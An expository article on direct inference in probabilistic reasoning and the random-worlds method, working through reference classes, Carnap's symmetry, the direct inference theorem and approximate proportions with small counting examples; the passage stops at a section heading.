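# Direct inference from proportions to individuals in the random-worlds method

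## What is direct inference, and why does it need a theory?

Direct inference is the step from a statistic about a class to a degree of belief about one of its members. A doctor who knows that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that a patient called Eric has jaundice, may conclude that Eric has hepatitis with probability 0.8. Few people use the term, but many reason this way. Paul Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* mentions insurance pricing, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. The philosopher David Stove, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction*, used the term for inference from a probability to a frequency, but in the literature on reasoning with statistics it means inference from a frequency to an individual.

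The random-worlds method is one attempt to explain why inference from proportions to individuals is good reasoning. The computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller developed it in the early 1990s as a general way of turning what an agent knows into degrees of belief. Roughly, the agent's degree of belief in a statement is the share of worlds in which it is true, among all possible worlds that fit the agent's knowledge.

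*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) uses the example of a doctor who has to decide how to treat a patient, Eric. Whether a treatment will help depends on the disease. Decision theory weighs the outcomes of each action by their probabilities, so the doctor can't apply it without a probability that Eric has hepatitis. The doctor's information, called the knowledge base, consists of percentages, strict laws ("all patients with hepatitis have jaundice"), rules of thumb ("patients with hepatitis typically have a fever") and a few facts about Eric. It does not include a probability that Eric in particular has hepatitis.

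### The percentage and the degree of belief

The 80% and the 0.8 belong to different kinds of statement. A possible world is one complete way things could be, including who has jaundice, who has hepatitis, and which individual is Eric. "About 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis" is true or false in a given world, and we can check it by counting. "The probability that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8" has no truth value in a single world, because there Eric either has the disease or doesn't. The 0.8 describes how an agent spreads confidence over many worlds, so it has meaning only relative to the whole set of worlds and a weighting over them.

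New evidence can also change one of the two numbers without changing the other. In *Probable Probabilities*, John Pollock (2007) imagines a make of car of which 9% have defective door locks. A buyer who inspects one car and finds its lock defective should raise the probability for that car to 1, while the figure for the make stays at 9%.

Confusing proportions with degrees of belief causes trouble in a formal language. One approach to uncertainty in the 1980s attached probabilities to the sentences of a logic. Bacchus (1988), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, showed that this does not capture statements about proportions. The approach can give "Tweety flies" a probability of 0.9, but it has no such simple way to express "More than 90% of birds fly." Attaching 0.9 to "all birds fly" does not work, because anyone who is more than 10% confident that a flightless bird exists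 must give that sentence a probability below 0.9. Requiring that each named individual fly with probability above 0.9, given that it is a bird, fails if one of the names belongs to a known ostrich, even though the statistic can still be true. The language therefore needs a separate way to state proportions. Halpern's 1990 paper, *An analysis of first-order logics of probability*, used a probability over the individuals in the domain for statistics and a probability over possible worlds for degrees of belief, and combined the two in one logic.

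A logic can express both proportions and degrees of belief without connecting them. Each obeys the axioms of probability, and Bacchus and colleagues point out that no other relation between them has to hold. Suppose a ward has ten jaundiced patients, eight of them with hepatitis, and the doctor knows this but not which of the ten is Eric. If the doctor is 90% confident that Eric is one of the two patients without hepatitis, the doctor's degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.1. This belief is perverse, but it violates no axiom. In *Objective Probability* (1987), the philosopher Henry Kyburg criticized the purely subjective view of probability for treating any distribution of belief as equally good, provided the numbers are consistent with each other. A further principle is needed to get from the proportion of 80% to a degree of belief of 0.8.

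### Reichenbach's rule

Most proposed principles of direct inference derive from the work of Hans Reichenbach, whose *Theory of Probability* appeared in English in 1949. Reichenbach held that to find a probability for an individual case, one must place it in a reference class, a class that contains the case and for which one has relevant figures. Any case belongs to many such classes, so one should use the narrowest for which one can compile "suitable statistics". The rule is thus to adopt the proportion in that class as the degree of belief, and to prefer a class to any broader class that contains it.

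Thorn's example is a neighbour's dog, Flint. If all one knows is that Flint is a dog and that 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. If one then learns that Flint is a dachshund and that, say, 12% of dachshunds have fleas, the probability becomes 0.12. It is still true that 5% of dogs have fleas, but this no longer supports a conclusion about Flint. Pollock calls this subset defeat.

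Bacchus and colleagues think both parts of the rule sensible in simple cases, while granting that even there nobody can call the answers "correct" in any absolute sense. What impresses them is how widely people agree on those answers. (They also count proportions in finite populations, whereas Reichenbach's official frequencies were limits in infinite sequences.)

The result depends heavily on which reference class counts as "suitable". Ronald Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, asks for the probability that the New York Mets will win their next baseball game, at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. There are figures for home games and for Gooden's home games, but none for games that Hernandez plays in. The narrowest class contains only the game in question, so its proportion of wins is either 0 or 1, and we don't yet know which. The rule therefore has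 to use a broader class, and we need a way to choose it.

Kyburg and Pollock both tried to give a theory of direct inference. In Kyburg's simplest version, in *Objective Probability*, one lists every class to which the individual is known to belong, with the known proportion for each. Where two classes have different proportions, one deletes the broader class if it contains the other, and deletes both if neither contains the other. Any remaining classes have the same proportion, which is taken as the probability. Kyburg later replaced exact proportions with intervals, on the ground that most statistical knowledge is approximate, and adjusted the rule for choosing between classes accordingly. Pollock built on Kyburg's work but treated direct inference as a defeasible reason, one that further information can override, and took its premises to be lawlike probabilities rather than proportions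 among actual cases.

Neither made the choice of class easy. In *The Reference Class* (1983) Kyburg conceded that users of the earlier system had found it hard to be sure they had the right one. Three troubles recur, together known as the reference class problem:

- Some classes are artificial: Eric belongs to the class consisting of himself and all the jaundiced patients *without* hepatitis, which is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients and contains almost nobody with hepatitis.
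- A narrow class may have only vague statistics, as when one knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do.
- Two classes may overlap without either containing the other: Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, and no figure exists for people who are both.

Some philosophers take the reference class problem as proof that direct inference cannot be objective, though Thorn observes that their arguments seldom go beyond describing the problem. The problem was hard to solve, and Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg were still looking for a better treatment of conflicting classes in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (1991), about thirty years after Kyburg's first work on the subject.

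Bacchus and colleagues conclude, more radically, that reference classes belong to one proposed solution and are not needed to state the original problem, which is how to get degrees of belief from knowledge. Looking for the right class assumes that a single statistic can stand in for everything the agent knows, and there is no reason to expect that when the agent knows a lot. Some relevant knowledge is not a statistic about a class. If the doctor knows that everyone with hepatitis has a fever, then the probability that Eric has hepatitis cannot exceed the probability that he has a fever, so anything relevant to whether he has a fever is also relevant to the diagnosis. Kyburg and Pollock allowed for statements known to be equivalent, but not for one-way implications like this one.

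### Indifference between possible worlds

The random-worlds alternative rests on an idea much older than Reichenbach's. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, where the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. This definition assumes what is now called the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to choose between them.

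The principle had a bad reputation for much of the twentieth century, partly because people confused frequencies with degrees of belief. Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, illustrates the confusion with a die. Someone who knows only that the die is a regular cube should give each face a probability of 1/6, and so should someone who knows that it is heavily loaded but has no idea towards which face. The second 1/6 is absurd as a prediction of how often each face will come up, and the frequency theorists, including Reichenbach, rejected the principle for that reason. Carnap replied that the principle concerns how to bet, not how often each face will come up, and that it would be arbitrary to favour one face without information favouring it.

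A more serious objection is that careless use of the principle leads to contradiction. Suppose an urn holds balls that are blue, red or yellow, in unknown numbers. With no reason to prefer "the first ball is blue" to "it is not blue", one gives each a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/4 each for red and yellow. Starting instead from "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2. Carnap's remedy was to fix one division into possibilities in advance and apply indifference only to that.

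But there is more than one candidate. For four balls, each black or white, Carnap's "method I" gives equal weight to the 2⁴ = 16 ways of colouring the individual balls. "Method II" gives equal weight to the five possible totals, from no black balls to four, and then divides each total's weight equally among the colourings that produce it. Carnap chose method II because under method I the colours of the first three balls make no difference to the probability that the fourth is black. Random worlds is a descendant of method I, and the same objection applies to it.

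Another ancestor is the logician W. E. Johnson, who in 1924 stated a "Permutation-Postulate", in effect the assumption that a pattern's probability does not depend on which individuals display it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he drew from it some of the consequences later associated with Carnap. This symmetry matters a good deal for direct inference, where the question is always whether a particular individual differs from the rest.

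Johnson and Carnap mostly considered simple properties of individuals and knowledge without statistics. The random-worlds papers kept the principle of indifference but greatly expanded what an agent could know. Grove, Halpern and Koller published a first version of their part in 1992, and with Bacchus they published a preliminary account in 1993 and the full paper in 1996. The full paper's argument for equal weights depends on the knowledge base containing everything the agent knows. Any reason for thinking one world likelier than another would already be in the knowledge base, so the agent has no reason to favour any world before taking it into account. The paper also applies the principle only to finite collections of worlds, because the paradoxes that did most to discredit it come from infinite and continuous ones. Bayesian statisticians usually let each person choose the prior probabilities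 that they then update on evidence, whereas the random-worlds method gives everyone the same prior.

Kyburg was close to this idea at the same time. In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (1992), he justified direct inference by the proportion of models (in effect, possible worlds) in which the conclusion is true, among those in which the premises are true. But he kept a selection function to pick which models count when a narrower class has vaguer statistics, so his method still involves something very like the old choice between classes.

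Bacchus and colleagues want to do without any such device. They define the degree of belief in a statement as the fraction of the worlds fitting the knowledge base in which the statement is true, in the limit as the number of individuals grows. From this definition alone they set out to derive both parts of Reichenbach's rule as theorems. In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994) add to the doctor's knowledge that Eric is a child and that about a quarter of patients have blue eyes. The fraction of worlds in which Eric has hepatitis still converges to 0.8, as expected, without anyone having to choose jaundiced patients as the right class or judge Eric's age irrelevant.

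## Why does a known proportion fix the degree of belief about an individual?

The random-worlds method gets the doctor's 0.8 by counting worlds, and the worlds it counts depend on the language of the knowledge base. Bacchus and colleagues start from ordinary first-order logic. It has predicates, such as Jaun(x) for "x has jaundice", names, such as Eric, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all x" and "there is an x". A predicate can take more than one argument, as in Child(x, y), which means that x is a child of y.

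The random-worlds method adds proportion expressions to this logic. ‖Hep(x)‖ₓ stands for the share of all individuals who have hepatitis, and ‖Hep(x)|Jaun(x)‖ₓ for the share of jaundiced individuals who do. The subscript x marks the variable that ranges over the individuals being counted. It binds that variable, as "for all x" does, so the expression describes a class rather than a particular individual. When a predicate has two places, the meaning depends on the subscript. ‖Child(x, y)‖ₓ is the share of individuals who are children of a given y. With subscript y, it is the share who are parents of a given x, and with both x and y, it is the share of all pairs in which x is a child of y. One can also add and multiply proportion expressions, and so state that two properties are statistically independent.

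The doctor's knowledge about Eric then consists of two formulas, Jaun(Eric) and ‖Hep(x)|Jaun(x)‖ₓ ≈ 0.8. The sign ≈ means "approximately equal", since the statistic isn't meant to be exact. The argument is the same with exact proportions, which make the counting easier to follow.

### Counting the worlds of a small ward

Suppose there are N individuals, numbered 1 to N. A world fixes which of them have each property, which pairs stand in each relation, and which individual each name denotes. There are 2ᴺ ways to fix a one-place predicate, 2 to the power N² ways to fix a two-place predicate, and N ways to fix a name. Grove and colleagues give a hospital example with four one-place predicates (hepatitis, jaundice, being a child, having blue eyes), one two-place predicate for who infected whom, and the name Eric. With five individuals, there are 2²⁰ × 2²⁵ × 5 worlds, about 176 trillion.

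For a statement φ and a knowledge base KB, the degree of belief at domain size N is the fraction

Pr_N(φ | KB) = #worlds_N(φ and KB) / #worlds_N(KB),

where #worlds_N counts the worlds of size N in which the sentence in brackets is true. If KB is true in no world of that size, the fraction has no value. The official degree of belief is the limit of this fraction as N grows, because an agent usually knows only that N is large. Bacchus and colleagues add that an agent who does know N, and knows it to be reasonably small, can simply use the fraction for that N.

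Suppose a ward has five patients, and the language describing it has one predicate, Hep, and one name, Eric. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to distribute hepatitis over the patients, and Eric can be any of the five, so there are 160 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 80 of them, so a doctor who knows nothing about the ward has a degree of belief of 1/2 that he has it.

Now the doctor learns that exactly 4/5 of the patients have hepatitis. Five of the 32 distributions fit this, one for each patient who might be the healthy one. In each distribution, the name "Eric" could refer to any of the five patients, which leaves 25 worlds. The table shows whether Eric has hepatitis in each world.

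| Healthy patient | Eric is 1 | Eric is 2 | Eric is 3 | Eric is 4 | Eric is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Of the 25 entries, 20 are "yes", so the degree of belief is 20/25 = 0.8. Each row alone also gives 0.8. Within a row, the medical facts stay the same and only which patient is named Eric changes. Since four of the five patients are ill, Eric is ill in four of the row's five entries.

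### The direct inference theorem

Bacchus and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem. Let c be a name, and let the knowledge base consist of ψ(c), which places c in a class ψ, plus any other information, KB′. Suppose the knowledge base implies that the proportion of φs among the ψs lies between α and β. If c does not occur in KB′, φ(x) or ψ(x), then the degree of belief in φ(c) also lies between α and β, provided that it exists. It does not exist if the fractions never settle to a limit. When α and β are both 0.8, the degree of belief is 0.8.

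The knowledge base does not have to contain the proportion itself, as long as the proportion follows from what it does contain. Suppose the doctor knows that 80% of hepatitis patients have jaundice, that 5% of all patients have hepatitis and that 10% of all patients have jaundice. Patients with both conditions then make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of all patients, which is 40% of the jaundiced ones. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, applied to proportions instead of probabilities. The 40% figure is true in every world that fits the knowledge base, so the theorem gives a degree of belief of 0.4 that Eric has hepatitis.

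The proof generalises the rows of the table. It takes all the worlds of a fixed size N that fit the knowledge base, and puts two worlds in the same group (a "cluster" in the paper) if they agree on everything except whom c denotes. Within a group, the class ψ contains the same set A of individuals in every world, because the description ψ(x) does not mention c. For the same reason, the members of A that have the property φ form the same set B in every world of the group.

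KB′ does not mention c either, so moving the name from one individual to another cannot make any part of it false. Of the things the agent knows, only ψ(c) restricts c, and it requires c to be in A. The group therefore contains exactly one world for each member of A. φ(c) is true in the worlds where c denotes a member of B, which make up |B|/|A| of the group. This is the proportion of φs among the ψs, so it lies between α and β.

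The fraction over all worlds is the average of the groups' fractions, weighted by group size. Since each group's fraction lies between α and β, the average does too.

A slightly larger ward shows that the sizes of the groups don't matter. Suppose there are ten patients and two predicates, Hep and Jaun, and the doctor knows that Eric has jaundice and that exactly 4/5 of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. The number of jaundiced patients must then be five or ten. If it is five, there are 252 ways to choose them, 5 ways to choose the one without hepatitis and 2⁵ = 32 ways to distribute hepatitis over the other five patients, which makes 40,320 groups of five worlds each. If it is ten, there are 45 ways to choose the two patients without hepatitis, which makes 45 groups of ten worlds each. The total is 201,600 + 450 = 202,050 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 161,280 + 360 = 161,640 of them, which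 is again exactly 0.8. The sum isn't needed to get this result, because Eric has hepatitis in 0.8 of the worlds in every group.

The argument works at every N for which the knowledge base is true in some world, so the result does not come from taking the limit. With the doctor's official, approximate statistic, the fraction lies within the tolerance around 0.8 at each such N, and taking the limits narrows this to 0.8.

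### What else the agent may know

The theorem covers a great many knowledge bases because KB′ can contain anything that does not mention c. For example, Bacchus and colleagues also tell the doctor that at most about 5% of all patients have hepatitis and that almost all patients with both jaundice and fever have it. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is still 0.8.

The doctor's degree of belief takes the low base rate into account, because the base rate restricts the worlds. If 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis and only 5% of all patients do, then at most 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of patients are jaundiced. This excludes every group of worlds in which jaundice is more common. In the remaining groups, four out of five jaundiced patients still have hepatitis, and Eric is jaundiced, so the degree of belief that he has hepatitis is still 0.8.

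The fever statistic works similarly. The doctor doesn't know whether Eric has a fever. In worlds where half of the jaundiced patients have a fever, practically all of that half have hepatitis, so 60% of the other half must have it for the overall share to be 80%. Eric's chance is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The narrower class would matter if the doctor took Eric's temperature, but it makes no difference while the doctor doesn't know whether Eric belongs to it.

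Facts about other people make no difference either. If the doctor learns that another patient, Tom, has hepatitis, the degree of belief that Eric has it stays at 0.8. In the five-patient ward with an exact proportion of 4/5, there are five choices for the healthy patient, four for Tom among the sick patients, and five for Eric, which gives 100 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 80 of them.

When the agent knows only a range for the proportion, the rest of the knowledge base can affect the degree of belief. Suppose the doctor of the five-patient ward knows that between 3/5 and 4/5 of the patients have hepatitis. There are 10 ways to choose three ill patients and 5 ways to choose four. The patient in question can be any of the five, so there are 50 worlds with a share of 0.6 and 25 with a share of 0.8. The average share is 50/75, or about 0.67. If the doctor then learns that Tom has hepatitis, Tom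 can be any of the ill patients, so there are 150 worlds with a share of 0.6 and 100 with a share of 0.8, and the average rises to 0.68. Both values lie in the range, as the theorem requires. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this departs from the older reference-class methods, since the statistic sets the limits and the remaining knowledge determines the position between them.

The theorem also applies to pairs and longer sequences of individuals. In one of the paper's examples, elephants typically like zookeepers but typically do not like Fred, who is a zookeeper. Clyde is an elephant and Eric is another zookeeper. To find the degree of belief that Clyde likes Eric, one groups the worlds that differ only in whom "Clyde" and "Eric" denote. If the worlds in a group have three elephants and two zookeepers, and the elephant likes the zookeeper in five of the six possible pairs, then Clyde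 likes Eric in five of the group's six worlds. According to the knowledge base, the proportion of pairs in which the elephant likes the zookeeper is approximately 1, so the degree of belief is 1.

The theorem does not apply to Clyde and Fred using the general statistic about elephants and zookeepers, because Fred's name occurs elsewhere in the knowledge base, in the statement that elephants typically do not like Fred. That statement gives a different statistic, that the proportion of elephants that like Fred is approximately 0. The theorem applies to this statistic because only Clyde's name is varied, and it occurs nowhere else. The degree of belief that Clyde likes Fred is therefore 0. Fred's name can be part of the property because only the name being varied must be absent from it.

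### Why the name must not occur elsewhere

Bacchus and colleagues use two counterexamples to show that the condition on the name is necessary. The name is part of the property φ in one and part of the class ψ in the other.

An example is the property "Q(x) or x = c". If Q is hepatitis and c is Eric, this is the property of having hepatitis or being Eric. If about half of all individuals have it and the agent knows nothing else, the theorem without the condition would give a degree of belief of 0.5 that Eric has the property. But Eric has it by definition, so the correct value is 1. The proof fails because the set B is no longer the same throughout a group. Moving the name from one individual to another changes who has the property, and the bearer of the name always has it.

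Suppose the class is defined by "(P(x) and x ≠ c) or not P(x)", where P is hepatitis and c is Eric. The class contains everyone other than Eric, and it contains Eric exactly when he does not have hepatitis. Suppose also that the agent knows Eric belongs to the class and about half of its members have hepatitis. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is then 0 rather than 0.5, because his membership implies that he does not have it.

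These contrived-looking examples use the same trick that produces the artificial class mentioned earlier, which contains Eric and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis. One cannot describe that class without naming Eric, so the theorem never applies to it.

The name can also occur in the rest of the knowledge base, and this is much more common in practice. Suppose the doctor of the five-patient ward, where exactly 4/5 have hepatitis, also knows that Tom has hepatitis and that Eric and Tom are different people. There are still five choices for the healthy patient and four for Tom, but now only four for Eric, which gives 80 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 60 of them, because three of his four choices are ill patients, so the degree of belief is 0.75 instead of 0.8. The difference shrinks as the ward grows. With 100 patients, 80 of them ill, the degree of belief is 79/99, or about 0.798,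 and in the limit it is 0.8.

When the condition fails, the theorem gives no answer, though the right answer may still equal the proportion. The condition also makes the theorem narrow. If the doctor learns that Eric is tall as well as jaundiced, ψ must become the class of tall jaundiced patients, for which there may be no statistics. Bacchus and colleagues need a further theorem to let the doctor disregard Eric's height.

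### Which priors support direct inference

The proof uses the equal weighting of worlds only once, to get from "c can denote any member of A" to "each member of A accounts for an equal share of the group". The relative weights of the groups don't matter, because every group has a share between α and β. The theorem therefore holds for any prior (any weighting of the worlds before the agent takes the knowledge base into account) that gives equal weight to worlds that differ only in whom the name denotes.

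The rows of the table can therefore have any weights. For example, the doctor could be 90% sure that patient 1 is the healthy one and divide the remaining 10% equally among the other four rows. Eric still has hepatitis with probability 0.8, as long as the doctor gives the five columns equal probability within each row.

The perverse doctor's prior in the earlier ten-patient ward is wrong because it does not treat the possible bearers of a name alike. The ten worlds in a group differ only in which patient is Eric, but the doctor gives two of them a weight of 0.45 each and the other eight a weight of 0.0125 each.

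The theorem partly gives back what was assumed, since treating the bearers alike means, within one group, that Eric is equally likely to be any of the jaundiced patients. But this assumption is about names and is made once, without reference to any class or statistic. The theorem then covers every class and every knowledge base that meets its condition. That condition comes from the proof, whereas the older theories had to add separate rules against artificial classes.

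A probability that holds for every individual may not hold for an individual picked out by name. Suppose that only the five worlds on the diagonal of the table are possible, the ones in which Eric is the healthy patient, and that they are equally likely. Each numbered patient then has hepatitis with probability 0.8, since each is ill in four of the five worlds. But the probability that Eric has hepatitis is 0, because "Eric" refers to whichever patient is healthy in each world.

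*Irrelevance and Conditioning in First-Order Probabilistic Logic* (Koller and Halpern, 1996) addresses this kind of failure. Koller and Halpern observe that the logic alone does not let us substitute a name into a universal rule or ignore irrelevant information, although people do both all the time. They show that both patterns of reasoning rest on a first-order version of probabilistic independence. In the ward, who Eric is must be independent of who is ill.

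Independence in the prior is not enough, because new information can remove it. Who Eric is and who has hepatitis are independent under the uniform prior, but not once the agent learns that Eric belongs to the peculiar class of people who either aren't Eric or don't have hepatitis. Koller and Halpern therefore give a procedure for determining when independence still holds after conditioning, and use it in an algorithm for reasoning from statistical knowledge bases. Bacchus and colleagues regard this work as a step towards describing exactly which priors have the direct inference property, and they report that the uniform prior is not the only one. Another is the "random propensities" prior, which they and others developed so that an agent could learn from samples.

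Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, saw that the result was robust long before there was a language for combining statistics with first-order logic. In Carnap's languages, each individual has a name that denotes the same individual in every possible state of the world. Eric might always be patient 1, for example, and the table would then have only its first column. The rows of that column differ in who is healthy, and four of the five contain "yes". This gives 0.8 only if the five rows have equal weight. Carnap ensures that they do by requiring a "symmetrical" weighting, in which two complete descriptions of the world have the same weight if exchanging individuals turns one into the other.

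The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates symmetry with four individuals, a, b, c and d, and one property. The 16 complete descriptions of which individuals have the property fall into five sets, according to whether zero, one, two, three or four individuals have it. These sets have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. Symmetry requires equal weights within each set but leaves the weights of the five sets open. If the agent knows that exactly three individuals have the property, only the four descriptions in that set remain possible. Since a has the property in three of them, the degree of belief that a has it is 3/4, whatever the weights of the other sets.

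Carnap states that if a proportion r of a population has some property, the probability that a given individual has it is r on every symmetrical weighting. A similar result holds for samples. If eight of ten patients have hepatitis, the probability that two particular patients both have it is 8/10 × 7/9 = 28/45, or about 0.62, again on every symmetrical weighting. Carnap also found that the answer does not depend on how logically broad or narrow the property is, although predictions from one sample to another do. For these reasons Carnap thought direct inference closer to deduction than other kinds of inductive inference.

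Carnap's two weighting methods, described earlier, are both symmetrical, so they agree whenever the agent knows the exact proportion. They can differ when the agent knows only a range. In the five-patient ward where between 3/5 and 4/5 have hepatitis, method I gives a degree of belief of 2/3, as random worlds does. Method II gives equal weight to there being three or four ill patients, so its degree of belief is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

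Carnap defended the symmetry requirement by arguing that an agent whose evidence does not mention c or d has no reason to expect more of one than of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the requirement coincides with what the statistician Bruno de Finetti called exchangeability, but subjective Bayesians treat exchangeability as an assumption that suits some cases and deny that rationality always demands it. Carnap later partly conceded the point. He accepted that a person's actual beliefs can be rational without being symmetrical, because the person has learned things that distinguish one individual from another, and he required symmetry only at the starting point, before any evidence. The random-worlds method likewise uses a prior that treats all names alike. Anything that distinguishes Eric goes into the knowledge base, and because that information mentions Eric,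 the theorem may no longer apply.

A subjective Bayesian whose beliefs about a group of individuals are exchangeable can therefore accept direct inference for that group and still reject the principle of indifference between worlds. The doctor's degree of belief of 0.8 is also weak evidence for the uniform prior in particular, since so many other priors lead to the same number. These priors give different answers only when the knowledge base does not fix the proportion, as in the choice between 2/3 and 0.7.

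## Why are proportions stated as approximately equal to a number?

The doctor's statistic uses ≈ instead of = because an exact proportion would restrict the possible number of patients. If exactly 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the number of jaundiced patients must be a multiple of five, and if exactly 79.3% do, it must be a multiple of 1,000. People who report percentages don't mean to imply this. Bacchus and colleagues observe that such a figure almost certainly summarizes a large pool of data.

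Exact proportions can also leave the limit that defines the degree of belief undefined. Suppose everyone in the ward has jaundice, and exactly 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. No world fits this description unless N, the number of patients, is a multiple of five. For every other N, the fraction of worlds in which Eric has hepatitis is undefined, so it has no limit as N grows.

### What the tolerance does

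The statement ‖Hep(x)|Jaun(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 0.8 is true in a world if the proportion in that world differs from 0.8 by at most τ₁, a small positive number called the tolerance. The sign ≼ᵢ means "approximately at most", so the left side may exceed the right by up to τᵢ. The subscript on ≈ or ≼ shows which tolerance applies.

In a ward of twelve patients, all with jaundice, a stated proportion of 0.8 with a tolerance of 0.05 allows the proportion with hepatitis to be anything from 0.75 to 0.85. Either nine patients (0.75) or ten (about 0.83) can therefore have it. There are 220 ways to choose nine patients out of twelve and 66 ways to choose ten. Eric can be any of the twelve, so 286 × 12 = 3,432 worlds fit. He has hepatitis in 220 × 9 + 66 × 10 = 2,640 of them, so the degree of belief that he has it is 2,640/3,432 = 10/13, or about 0.77.

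This is within the tolerance, as the direct inference theorem requires, but it is below 0.8 because nine cases can come about in more ways than ten. In larger wards the result moves closer to the lower edge of the tolerance. With 100 patients, there can be 75 to 85 cases, and the degree of belief is about 0.755. With 1,000 patients it is about 0.7505. Near the lower edge, each additional case divides the number of arrangements by roughly three, so almost all the worlds are within a few cases of the minimum. As N grows with the tolerance fixed at τ, the degree of belief tends to 0.8 − τ.

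The shift is always towards one half, since proportions nearer to one half have more arrangements. In an example from Grove and colleagues, if all one knows is that at most about 30% of individuals have some property, the degree of belief that a given individual has it tends to 0.3 + τ₁.

### Why the order of the limits matters

An agent usually knows the tolerances no better than N, only that they are small. The random-worlds method therefore adds a second limit to the one over N. Write Pr_N^τ(φ | KB) for the fraction Pr_N(φ | KB) when the tolerances are τ. The degree of belief is then, to a first approximation,

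Pr_∞(φ | KB) = lim_{τ→0} lim_{N→∞} Pr_N^τ(φ | KB).

The inner limit, over N, comes first. For Eric it gives 0.8 − τ, and letting the tolerance go to zero then gives 0.8.

Taking the limits in the reverse order would bring exact equality back, because shrinking the tolerance first leaves only the worlds in which the proportion is exactly 0.8. If N is fixed at 12, the possible proportions are multiples of 1/12. The nearest to 0.8 is 10/12, which is off by 1/30, so no world fits once the tolerance is below 1/30. With ten patients, the worlds with eight cases fit however small the tolerance gets.

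The random-worlds method takes the limit as the domain size N grows, with the tolerance τ held fixed, before it lets τ shrink to 0. The permitted range of proportions has width 2τ, so it contains a multiple of 1/N whenever N is at least 1/(2τ). With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, some worlds fit the stated proportion at every domain size from 500 upwards.

The random-worlds method covers only knowledge bases that Bacchus and colleagues call *eventually consistent*. A knowledge base is eventually consistent if, for all sufficiently small tolerances and all sufficiently large N, at least one world fits it. "There are exactly seven individuals" does not meet this condition.

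Even then, the fraction may never settle as N grows. For example, it might keep swinging between 0.8 − τ and 0.8 + τ. The inner limit then doesn't exist, but 0.8 is clearly the sensible answer because the swings shrink to zero as the tolerance does. The full definition therefore replaces the inner limit with two quantities that always exist. The lower limit (lim inf) is, roughly, the lowest value the fraction keeps returning to as N grows, and the upper limit (lim sup) is the highest. Here they are 0.8 − τ and 0.8 + τ. The degree of belief is the number that both approach as the tolerances go to zero. If they don't both approach the same number, there is no degree of belief.

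Bacchus and colleagues motivate the tolerances by measurement error and variation between samples. But the method takes the limit as the tolerances go to zero, so ≈ does not work as an error bar. Writing "≈ 0.8" treats the error as negligible. A doctor who knows only that the share is between 75% and 85% has to put that range into the knowledge base, and the degree of belief is then 0.75 rather than 0.8. Grove and colleagues report that the fractions converge quickly, so the limit is typically a very good approximation even for moderately large N and moderately small tolerances.

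### Rare penguins and conditional proportions

Approximate equality complicates statements about the share of a class that has some property. With exact equality, one can read ‖Fly(x)|Penguin(x)‖ₓ = 0.1 as shorthand for

‖Fly(x) and Penguin(x)‖ₓ = 0.1 × ‖Penguin(x)‖ₓ.

Multiplying out like this avoids dividing by zero in worlds without penguins, where the equation becomes 0 = 0 and the statement counts as true. Grove and colleagues also multiplied out approximate statements in an earlier version of their paper, but this turned out to be a mistake.

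Suppose an agent knows that penguins are rare, ‖Penguin(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 0, and that they rarely fly, ‖Fly(x)|Penguin(x)‖ₓ ≈₂ 0. Multiplying both sides of the second statement by the share of penguins gives ‖Fly(x) and Penguin(x)‖ₓ ≈₂ 0, which means only that flying penguins are a small share of all animals. That is no surprise if penguins are rare. For example, if ten of 1,000 animals are penguins and both tolerances are 0.01, all ten penguins could fly and flying penguins would still be only 1% of the animals, which is within the tolerance. The original statement allows at most 1% of the penguins to fly, so none of the ten can.

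Multiplying out the statement can change the degree of belief. If all we know about Tweety is that it is a penguin, the direct inference theorem gives a degree of belief of 0 that Tweety flies. With the multiplied-out statement and equal tolerances, the degree of belief would be 0.5, because the penguins could then divide into fliers and non-fliers in any proportion, and an even division can be arranged in the most ways.

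The repair is to write out the tolerance before multiplying. The statement that penguins rarely fly becomes ‖Fly(x)|Penguin(x)‖ₓ ≤ τ₂, and multiplying both sides by the share of penguins gives

‖Fly(x) and Penguin(x)‖ₓ ≤ τ₂ × ‖Penguin(x)‖ₓ.

The tolerance now shrinks in proportion to the size of the class. Flying penguins can make up at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the 1,000 animals, or a tenth of an animal. In general, ‖ψ|θ‖ ≈ᵢ α requires ‖ψ and θ‖ to be within τᵢ × ‖θ‖ of α × ‖θ‖, whereas the faulty version requires it only to be within τᵢ. Worlds with no θs still satisfy the statement for any α.

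### A separate tolerance for each statistic

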